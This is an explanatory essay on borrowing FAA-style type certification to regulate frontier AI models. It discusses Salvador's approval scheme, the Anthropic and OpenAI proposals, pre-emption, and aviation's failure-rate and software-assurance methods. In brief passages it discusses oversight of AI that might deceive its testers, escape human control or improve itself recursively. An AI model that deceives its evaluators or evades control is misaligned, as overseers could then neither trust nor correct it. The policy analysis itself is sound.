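# Aviation-style safety certification for AI systems: what could be borrowed and whether it would pre-empt regulation

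## How aviation is regulated and who wants the same for AI

Under proposed aviation-style certification for AI, a developer could not release a highly capable model until a public authority, or a private body licensed by it, found that the model met a safety standard. The proposal is modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, factories, airlines and pilots. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for applying the FAA's method to AI, calls this approval regulation, meaning that a firm may not sell a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the evidence of tests. Certification is a broader term for any formal finding that a product or organisation meets a stated standard, and under a voluntary scheme a developer could legally decline to seek it. The difference matters for politics as well as safety,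 because voluntary certification might lead to binding rules or might relieve legislators of the need to write any.

### The chain of approvals

A passenger flight needs more than one FAA certificate to be legal. The manufacturer of a new airliner first needs a type certificate, which approves the design. To get one, it agrees on a list of requirements with the agency and then shows through analysis, inspection and flight tests that the design meets them. A production certificate covers the factory. The agency audits the manufacturer's quality system to see whether it can keep building aircraft that match the approved design, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The agency can revoke that certificate if the aircraft no longer matches its design or is no longer fit to fly, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification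 of Aircraft*.

An approved aircraft still needs an approved operator. An airline must hold an operating certificate, with specifications that name the regions where it may fly. Federal regulations in the eCFR forbid a company to advertise flights before the FAA has authorised it to run them. The agency also approves airlines' maintenance programmes and certifies repair stations, pilots, mechanics and dispatchers, according to a chart of its roles, *Continued Operational Safety*. Salvador's plan for AI borrows mainly from the first step in this process, the approval of the design.

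The FAA oversees aircraft safety but does not guarantee it. *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft*, the National Research Council's 1998 review of the agency's certification service, explained that the manufacturer is responsible for building a sound aircraft and the airline for keeping it sound. The FAA polices both, partly through spot checks and partly through private persons it authorises to make findings on its behalf. In 1984 the US Supreme Court barred two sets of claimants from suing the agency for negligent certification, holding that the law required it to promote air safety, not to ensure it.

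The same review records that the FAA's certification service put the safety of aircraft already in service first, writing rules and policy second, and issuing new certificates third. Proposals for AI usually invoke the third, approval before sale.

### The accident investigator and the confidential reports

Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency separate from the FAA, with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB determines a probable cause and issues recommendations. It has no power to write or enforce rules, according to *National Transportation Safety Board*, an overview of the agency. When Congress set up the board in 1967, its money and administrative support came through the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent. A 1975 law cut those ties. Independence matters because an accident may trace back to something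 the FAA approved, and investigators who worked for the FAA would be judging their own employer.

Near misses are reported to a different agency, NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send it accounts of unsafe events. Reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and the system has received more than 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* page. The FAA pays for the system and grants limited immunity to those who use it. Because NASA runs it, pilots report their mistakes to an agency that has no say over their licences.

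### How federal regulation began

In the early years of American flying, the federal government had no formal role in aircraft safety. A 1925 law let the Post Office hire private airlines to carry mail, which gave struggling carriers some hope of a steady income. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, many aviation leaders wanted federal rules because they thought the public needed a reason to trust air travel. Opponents distrusted government interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states, an argument now being made again about AI. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board to study the question, and after it recommended federal regulation, he signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The FAA's history attributes the act to the urging of industry leaders, who believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action.

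The Department of Commerce moved quickly, issuing its first rules on 31 December 1926 and its first type certificate the following March, for an open-cockpit biplane called the Buhl Airster. Owners, pilots and mechanics already in the business who applied by 1 May 1927 could carry on until 1 July while the department dealt with their applications, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's profile of the first federal aviation regulator. Those who did not apply faced a $500 fine. The same department promoted aviation, licensed it and investigated its accidents, and the roles of regulator and investigator were not separated until decades later.

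The 1926 Act is good evidence that an industry can sincerely ask for binding regulation. It is much weaker evidence for voluntary certification, because licences were compulsory from the start for aircraft in interstate commerce. The early airlines also had different motives from AI companies, since they had to win over a public that was nervous about flying, while AI companies have found customers without any certificate.

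### Approval first, or recall afterwards

American carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, under a law passed in 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve models before they go on sale. It tests cars already on the market, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls, which require the manufacturer to fix the fault at its own expense.

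Drugs are regulated much like aircraft, and Salvador opens with the episode that led to this. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common antibiotic after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

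Which system suits a product depends a good deal on how much harm a fault does before anyone notices and whether the maker can recall the product. An AI developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once a thief has copied them.

### Frontier models and two kinds of pre-emption

The proposals for AI target frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Salvador defines them by capability, as generally capable models near the state of the art, while legislators have mostly settled on a threshold for the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines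 the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) notes. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same figure, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate a model's computing power before training begins. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, and one of the main difficulties Salvador lists for approval regulation is that such a threshold may do a poor job of filtering out safe models.

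Pre-emption has two meanings in this debate. One of them, political pre-emption, is voluntary action by an industry that makes binding rules less likely, delays them or weakens them. In 1994, for example, while a bill to create a federal ratings commission was before the Senate, American video game publishers set up their own age-rating board, and Congress never passed the bill.

Legal pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override several state laws, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Legal and political pre-emption can conflict.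 A compulsory federal certificate might displace state rules, but it would itself be the kind of binding rule that political pre-emption prevents.

### From Senate testimony to the FAA as a model

The idea of licensing or testing frontier models reached a wide audience through Senate hearings in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licences if necessary. In July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the same subcommittee that new models should have to pass a series of safety tests before release, and compared the models to cars and aeroplanes. Salvador counts both men among public supporters of approval regulation, along with Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND.

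Salvador's 2024 report set out an aviation-style certification process for AI that would begin before training. A developer would need the regulator's authorisation for any training run above a large computing threshold. The two would agree on the requirements for release during training, which would be monitored, and experiments to show compliance would follow. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions for lawful deployment. The process would start early because thieves could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, long before any sale.

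Anthropic, meanwhile, asked for more limited regulation for several years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains that the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for detailed legislation, which might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. By Amodei's account, the evidence has since changed, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had abilities that exposed serious cybersecurity risks. The essay calls for binding regulation and names the FAA as the agency to copy.

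Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers might be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls cars, aeroplanes and drugs the best analogy, but the power to block a release makes the scheme closer to the regulation of aeroplanes and drugs, since cars go on sale without prior approval. He adds that stricter measures may be needed later if models come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft.

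The main reason for wanting approval is the scale of the possible harm. Amodei argues that frontier models, like aircraft, are becoming essential to the economy and could kill large numbers of people if they are badly designed or operated. A duty to disclose does not stop a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself has reported to be dangerous. Salvador adds that approval is practical because developers build models in much the same sequence of steps, so a regulator knows where to put its checkpoints, and because the cost of training keeps the number of models small. Mandatory tests would also give the government information that only the companies now hold. Salvador also cites the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count does not include the 67 people killed in January 2025 when a regional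 jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, or the 346 who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The record remains very good, but it cannot be credited to certification alone, because air traffic control, pilot training and accident investigation also contributed.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. Heavy testing costs do favour companies that can afford them, but the airlines of 1926 also had commercial motives, and the rules they asked for were worth having. A more serious objection is that regulators may not know what to require or how to test for it. Two of the five main challenges on Salvador's list are writing a complete set of requirements that a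 model can demonstrably meet, and devising experiments that reliably show it meets them. The FAA can check a new wing against standards that it and its predecessors have revised for a century, while an AI regulator would have to start deciding which systems to approve before it had such standards. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed private evaluators, argues that the technology moves too fast for any fixed set of rules and that competing evaluators could keep up better. Others object to how much state law federal regulation would displace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but still judged it net-negative as written for this reason.

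### Where federal legislation stands

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, and states were legislating in the absence of one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's midterm elections but will share power with a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

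The bill to watch is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it the same day to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

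## How an aircraft design is approved and what the AI version would be

Salvador's plan copies type certification, whose procedure is in Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The safety standards a design must meet are in other parts, mainly Part 25 for airliners. Several people have now drafted a similar procedure for AI, but nobody has drafted safety standards equivalent to Part 25.

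### From drawing to certificate

A manufacturer applies with a three-view drawing of the aircraft and whatever preliminary data it has. The design must normally meet the rules in force on the day of filing, which gives the engineers a fixed target. An application for an airliner is valid for five years. A company that overruns can file again or ask for an extension, but either way it may have to meet newer rules.

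The FAA and the company then settle the certification basis, the list of requirements for this one design. Most of an airliner's list comes from Part 25. If the design has a novel or unusual feature that the standards do not adequately cover, the FAA writes a special condition, a rule for that aircraft that must provide the same level of safety as the existing standards. Boeing's 787 needed several. It used lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and feed their own fires, and the existing rules dealt with older kinds of battery. So in 2007 the FAA issued special conditions requiring, among other things, that the design prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

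For each item on the list, the two sides agree on a means of compliance, meaning the test, analysis or inspection that the FAA will accept as proof. Some requirements are concrete. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, for three seconds. A full cabin must be able to empty in 90 seconds through half of the exits. Compliance for software and electronics relies more on analysis of what could fail and how often.

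The company does most of the testing. Before the official tests, it must show that the test aircraft matches the drawings, so that the results apply to the design. FAA pilots take part in the flight tests that follow. The aircraft must also fly at least 150 hours to show that it and its equipment are reliable, or 300 hours if it has turbine engines of a type new to certified aircraft.

At the end, the company signs a statement that the design meets every requirement, and the FAA makes its own findings, often through company employees authorised to act for it. The agency can accept a departure from a rule if something else in the design compensates for it. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so it can refuse a certificate to a design that meets every requirement but has a hazard the requirements missed. The certificate covers the design, its operating limits and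 the rules it met.

The FAA says certifying a new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years. Boeing applied for the 787's certificate in March 2003 and received it in August 2011. The 737 MAX, a revision of an older design, took from January 2012 to March 2017. Manufacturers rarely separate certification spending from development spending, so the FAA's labour is a better guide to the cost. Its staff did about 200,000 hours of technical work on the 787 and 110,000 on the MAX, and the agency generally does not charge American companies for such work.

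The FAA's eight-year timetable would not work for AI, because nobody would still want a model by the time it was approved. Chinese laboratories released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the Anthropic chief's proposals.

### One model through Salvador's gates

A hypothetical company wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The regulator in Salvador's scheme is a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, though another agency would work equally well. The process has five phases, and the company needs the agency's approval to move from one to the next.

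The AI process would begin with informal talks about the design and which capabilities the company could hope to prove safe. The company would then report how much computing power it plans to use. Most projects below the threshold would go no further in the process, but the agency could include a smaller model if it had a new architecture or another novel feature. A company might lie about its plans, though Salvador thinks training runs above the threshold cost too much to be easy to hide.

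A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials now takes charge, much as an FAA board oversees large aircraft projects. It decides how closely to supervise the company based on the company's experience and how novel the model is. The company's application to train the model describes its architecture and data, how customers will access it, the number of operations in the training run, the safety measures, and the security of the data centres. The agency could certify data centres in advance, each up to a certain security level, so that companies would train the most capable models only where even a foreign state would struggle to steal them.

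The most original part of the application is a set of forecasts. Developers can save and test copies of a model, called checkpoints, at any point during training. The company would have to predict how well the checkpoints will perform, with a margin of error, and defend its reasoning to the board. It might forecast that halfway through training the model will answer 40 to 55 per cent of a set of hard virology questions correctly. If the model then answered 70 per cent correctly, neither the company nor the agency would have understood what was being built, and the agency could pause the run or tighten its supervision. Deliberately forecasting high would also cost the company money, because the agency would require stricter safety and security measures for a higher forecast.

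If the board is satisfied, the agency issues a training authorisation, which the company must have before it starts training. This loosely resembles the experimental certificate that a prototype aircraft needs before its first flight. But a manufacturer can build the prototype without the FAA's permission, and a prototype is harder for thieves to copy than a trained model.

While the model trains under monitoring, the company and the agency write the certification basis and plan experiments to test whether the model satisfies each item on it. One item might be that the model gives novices no material help in making a dangerous pathogen, and the matching experiment might compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. After training, the company runs the experiments and the agency checks the results against the certification basis. If the model passes, the agency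 issues a deployment card, which states the conditions for lawful release, and instructions for continued safety, which state what the company must do after release. The card might allow the company to offer access through its own website but forbid it to publish the weights.

An aircraft manufacturer knows most of its certification basis before it builds a prototype, but the AI company would pay for a training run before it knew the full requirements for release. In 2024 Salvador put the cost of the most capable models at more than $100 million each, rising to $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. There is good reason to complete the requirements after training, since developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. But once a company has spent that much, the agency will be under pressure to write requirements that the model can meet. The early talks and the forecasts reduce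 this danger but do not remove it.

### Five obstacles

Salvador names five main challenges to implementing the scheme, and aviation has solved some of them better than others. One is unsanctioned deployment. An airline cannot easily carry passengers on an uncertified aircraft unnoticed, but an AI developer could use an unapproved model internally. It could also release a different model from the one the agency tested, leave out the required safeguards, or falsify its experiments.

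Writing complete requirements and devising reliable experiments look like the two hardest challenges. The other obstacles would let some models slip through or slow certification down, but a certificate based on incomplete requirements or a bad experiment would be misleading and might lead customers to trust a dangerous model. Progress since 2024 has been modest. In a close reading of OpenAI's proposals, Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that there are still no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI self-improvement, or even cyber and biological capability.

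The fourth challenge is that a computing threshold may be a poor filter. Salvador describes Gopher as the best model of 2021. It had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Mistral-7B, released in late 2023, outperformed it with 7 billion. As methods improve, developers may be able to train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold. The agency could lower the threshold, but more models would then need approval.

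The last is the harm to innovation. A long approval process is hardest on small and new companies, which may need subsidies to get through it, and Salvador accepts that regulation must not make the United States and its allies lose their lead in AI. An agency could start by requiring approval before sale and later require it before training too, as models became more attractive to thieves. That would lighten the burden at first but leave the early stages of development unguarded.

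### The gates now on offer

A June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the federal government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. *Free to Build*, from the newsletter aicentral, points out that developers still decide what to release and when. Within days of the order, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed compulsory measures. OpenAI's blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, evaluate frontier models before release. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the June essay by its chief executive, Amodei. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for legislation that would also control training and internal use.

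| Scheme | What triggers the gate | Who decides | What happens on failure or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certification | An application to approve a new design | The FAA | No certificate until the design passes, however long that takes |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | A plan to train with more than 10²⁶ operations | A federal agency, through an expert board | No training, or no release, until the agency approves |
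| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | The planned release of a frontier model | CAISI evaluates, but the developer decides | The developer may release the model after a bad result, or if CAISI misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Training above 10²⁵ operations by a developer with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Outside evaluators assess; an agency acts on violations, perhaps only through a court | Fines, a ban on releasing further models, or limits on models already in use |
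| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Training, internal use or release of a new frontier model | A government agency, with licensed private testers | The government may block any of the three |

If a review runs late, the product stays off the market under the FAA's scheme and Salvador's, but it can be released under OpenAI's. American drug law once worked similarly to OpenAI's proposal. Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and gave the agency stronger powers. But even the 1938 law let the agency refuse a drug, as its reviewer Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could report alarming findings but could not block the release.

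Khan concludes that the evaluation would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, a term that several of its duties depend on, and would have CAISI develop its methods together with the companies it evaluates. The evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint isn't certification in the FAA's sense, because no result can keep a product off the market. A bad result could still hurt a developer, since the blueprint includes conditions on government purchasing and keeps developers liable for severe harms. The evaluation would also add information, and a government that learned of a danger could at least warn people.

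Anthropic's framework has more force, though less than the comparison with the FAA suggests. It covers the same four dangers as Amodei's June essay. Developers would test their own models for these risks and publish the results, and within six months of the law's enactment they would have to engage outside evaluators regularly. The evaluators would review the developer's latest risk report, which is due at least every six months. The framework does not require an outside evaluation before each release, so a model could be released between reviews.

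Anthropic describes its ways of blocking unsafe models as options for legislators to mix. In the main one, an agency could act after any of four violations: 

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

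The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, with a faster process for imminent dangers. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

That last safeguard would give up one of the FAA's most useful powers. If the FAA finds some feature of a design unsafe, it can refuse a certificate even when the design has passed every item on the list. Under the safeguard, if a developer filed every report and hired a competent evaluator who found no significant risk, the AI agency could do nothing, even if its own scientists became convinced that the model could help a terrorist build a weapon. Anthropic has a serious reason for the safeguard, since an agency with broad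 discretion could favour one developer or punish another for political reasons. Court enforcement and equal treatment of equally capable models, both also on Anthropic's list, would guard against that with less loss of safety.

Hot Air estimates that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times Anthropic's threshold, and objects that the threshold defines the frontier far too broadly. This would be a strong objection to a rule based on computing power alone, but the framework's revenue and spending tests exempt small companies, so the low threshold mainly brings in the lesser models of large ones. Salvador's threshold of 10²⁶ excluded every existing model in 2024, but a typical frontier model now exceeds it about tenfold if Hot Air's estimate is right.

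Amodei's November plan puts checks earlier in development, as Salvador's scheme did. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would carry out mandatory tests, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would close a gap in the June framework, whose remedies cover only models that a developer has released or is about to release.

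The plan's other two elements have no real counterpart in aviation. One is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The other element would let an agency block models that pass set levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security," a phrase from the essay quoted in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The agency would not have to show that the model posed an imminent danger. The FAA does not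 limit how much better Boeing's next aircraft may be, or make Boeing wait before using one design to work on another. Both elements would control the speed of a whole industry, and a legislator could support certification without them.

OpenAI moved in the same direction that day. According to Deutscher, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive levels of capability. That is much closer to a mandatory checkpoint than the evaluation OpenAI proposed in June.

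Some critics want stricter measures, such as the bill from Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan's mandatory reports and tests but doubts that they would constrain developers. The main developers already test their models before release, and a company that wanted to game a risk report probably could. An aircraft evacuation test is enforceable because its 90-second limit is set in advance, and none of the AI proposals yet includes a comparable numerical limit.

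### What exactly would the certificate cover?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simplistic approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly. They gave four reasons: the regulated product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many different parties develop and use a model. They did not reject approval altogether, and thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties.

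An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug company applies to sell a particular compound, at a particular dose, for a particular disease. The same AI model may draft a contract, tutor a child, control laboratory equipment and look for security flaws in a bank's software, and its customers can connect it to new tools or train it further on their own data. Salvador proposes certifying the model itself and leaving out the systems that other companies build with it. That gives the regulator one thing to examine, but a model that is harmless in conversation may be dangerous when it has a bank password and can act without supervision.

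Aviation offers a partial answer, because the FAA approves an aircraft only for certain uses. The type certificate sets limits on weight, speed and altitude, and a manufacturer that wants its aircraft to fly in icing conditions must show that it can do so safely. An AI certificate could likewise approve a model for use on the developer's own servers, with filters and monitoring, and forbid the developer to publish the weights. If the model gained a new ability, such as running laboratory robots, the regulator could add a special condition with its own experiments. The regulator also would not need to examine every use, because Anthropic's four risks greatly narrow what it must test. For example, an agency testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon can ignore unrelated abilities such as writing poetry.

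Limits on use work well in aviation partly because pilots are trained and licensed and have strong reasons to follow them. A chatbot has anonymous users, some of whom try to break the limits, and Salvador wrote in 2024 that new ways around models' safeguards were appearing every month. The limits on a deployment card would bind the developer, which can monitor its customers and cut them off, but they would not restrain someone who had a copy of the weights. This reply to Carpenter and Ezell is therefore fairly good for models that stay on a developer's servers, but weak for models whose weights are public, because a regulator would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

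Special conditions would also be hard to borrow. The FAA writes one to make a novel feature as safe as the existing rules make everything else, but AI has no existing rules to match, so almost the whole certification basis would consist of special conditions. The closest case in aviation is the electric air taxi, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. Joby Aviation applied for a type certificate in 2018. The FAA first planned to use its rules for small aeroplanes with special conditions added, but decided in 2022 to write a separate set of requirements, which it published in final form in March 2024. The FAA was able to handle the new kind of aircraft, but settling the requirements took more than five years, even with a century of experience with wings, rotors and motors to draw on.

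The FAA's 2007 special conditions for the 787's batteries addressed the right hazard, but the agency accepted inadequate evidence that the design met them. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, another overheated in flight over Japan nine days later, and the FAA grounded the fleet. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not designed for the most severe effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had failed to notice this during certification. An AI agency could easily repeat the mistake. "The model must not escape human control" is an easy requirement to write, but an agency under pressure to approve a model might accept whatever experiment happened to exist as proof that the model met it.

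Deep uncertainty makes this worse. Engineers knew before 2007 that lithium-ion batteries could catch fire, and they could make one do so in a laboratory. Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system, so a regulator would have to judge how well experiments predict one without any past cases to check them against. Testing would still be useful, since it is important to know if a model deceives its testers. But a pass should count for less than in aviation, at least until experience shows which tests predict trouble.

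Harm from an AI system could spread, which strengthens the case for approval before release but makes testing harder. A plane crash kills people on board and sometimes on the ground, but the harm does not spread further. An AI-designed pathogen or a self-spreading cyberattack could reach people who had never used the model, and withdrawing the model would not stop either. Testers would learn little about how far the damage might spread by experimenting on the model alone.

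Aviation regulators issue separate certificates to engine makers, airlines and repair shops. An AI regulator could do the same for companies that retrain a model or connect it to powerful tools. It would then have thousands of applicants, but Salvador's argument that an agency could examine each one quickly and well depends on there being only a handful.

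## What counts as safe enough, and why AI has no such number

The FAA's limit for a system failure that would normally destroy an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. This is the strictest limit, because section 25.1309 of the airliner rules tolerates a failure more readily the less harm it would do. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on meeting the rule, assigns a probability to each degree of harm. The last column of the table gives the matching level in DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

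| Severity | What the failure could do | Tolerated probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
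| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

These rates are averages over the service life of every aircraft of the type. The FAA also allows some leeway, so a calculated rate of three in a billion can still pass.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to faulty systems, which gave an allowance of one accident from systems per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each may use up a hundredth of the allowance, or one accident per billion hours. The 100 was an assumption, since nobody had counted the possible failures.

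The FAA first attached numbers to its wording in 1982 and still treats them as an aid to engineering judgement. Meeting them provides some of the evidence a design needs, but not necessarily all of it. The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however good its record.

Engineers check the number with a fault tree rather than by testing an airliner for a billion hours. They start from the catastrophe and work backwards, mapping the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable if three separate hydraulic systems all fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the engineers multiply the three probabilities and get one in a trillion. Suppose the aircraft also becomes uncontrollable if a main valve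 sticks after its backup has failed unnoticed. Each valve fails once in a million hours, and mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already broken is at most one in 1,000. Multiplying that by the main valve's one in a million gives one in a billion. Either route is enough to cause the catastrophe, so the engineers add the two probabilities, and nearly all of the total comes from the valves.

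The hidden failure contributes most of the risk, so the FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can last. The fault tree also makes a figure as small as one in a billion credible. Nobody could measure that rate directly, but a manufacturer can measure rates of one in 10,000 hours on a test bench or in service and use the tree to combine them.

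The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. More than 100 of the 296 people aboard died. The FAA's guidance treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

The engineers must also judge the severity correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down, as only a "major" failure in normal flight because it assumed pilots would quickly counter it. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and in the two MAX crashes the pilots never regained control. After those crashes, Congress passed an instruction to have manufacturers clearly document how systems fail and how long pilots take to respond, which the 2024 guidance carries out.

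Aviation safety analysis does not assign a probability to every danger. It excludes sabotage, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by crews or mechanics. The FAA also exempts some evacuation equipment because evacuations can unfold in too many ways, and requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment instead. So even aviation has no failure rate for deliberate attack or human error, and an AI regulator would have to spend much of its time on both.

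### Why software has levels and no failure rate

Hydraulic pumps wear out, and engineers can measure how their failures are spread over time. Software does not wear out, but a programming error is there from the first flight and will produce the same fault whenever the same conditions arise. Carrying three copies of the program does not protect against the error, because all three contain it. A complex system also has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all.

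The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how the company developed the software, an approach it calls development assurance. Under DO-178C, software that could contribute to a catastrophe is level A and must meet 71 objectives. Level B has 69, level C 62 and level D 26, while software with no effect on safety is level E and has none. Many objectives concern the link between requirements and code. The code must implement every requirement, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement.

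The tests become more thorough as the level rises. At level C, they must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds a check on each condition inside a decision. For example, if the program reverses the engines' thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and the throttles are idle, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the result. For many level A objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

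DO-178C does not convert its software levels into failure rates, so a Level A rating does not mean that anyone has measured the software failing only once in a billion hours. The reasoning is that very careful work leaves few dangerous errors, and the safety record of airliners supports this reasonably well. The 737 MAX shows the limit of that reasoning, because its MCAS software largely met its requirements but the requirements were wrong.

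This method lets a regulator certify a program without knowing its failure rate, but only if engineers can explain what each part of the program is for. That makes it a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears, because engineers don't write the billions of numbers inside a language model and can't match each one to a requirement.

### Thirty million conversations

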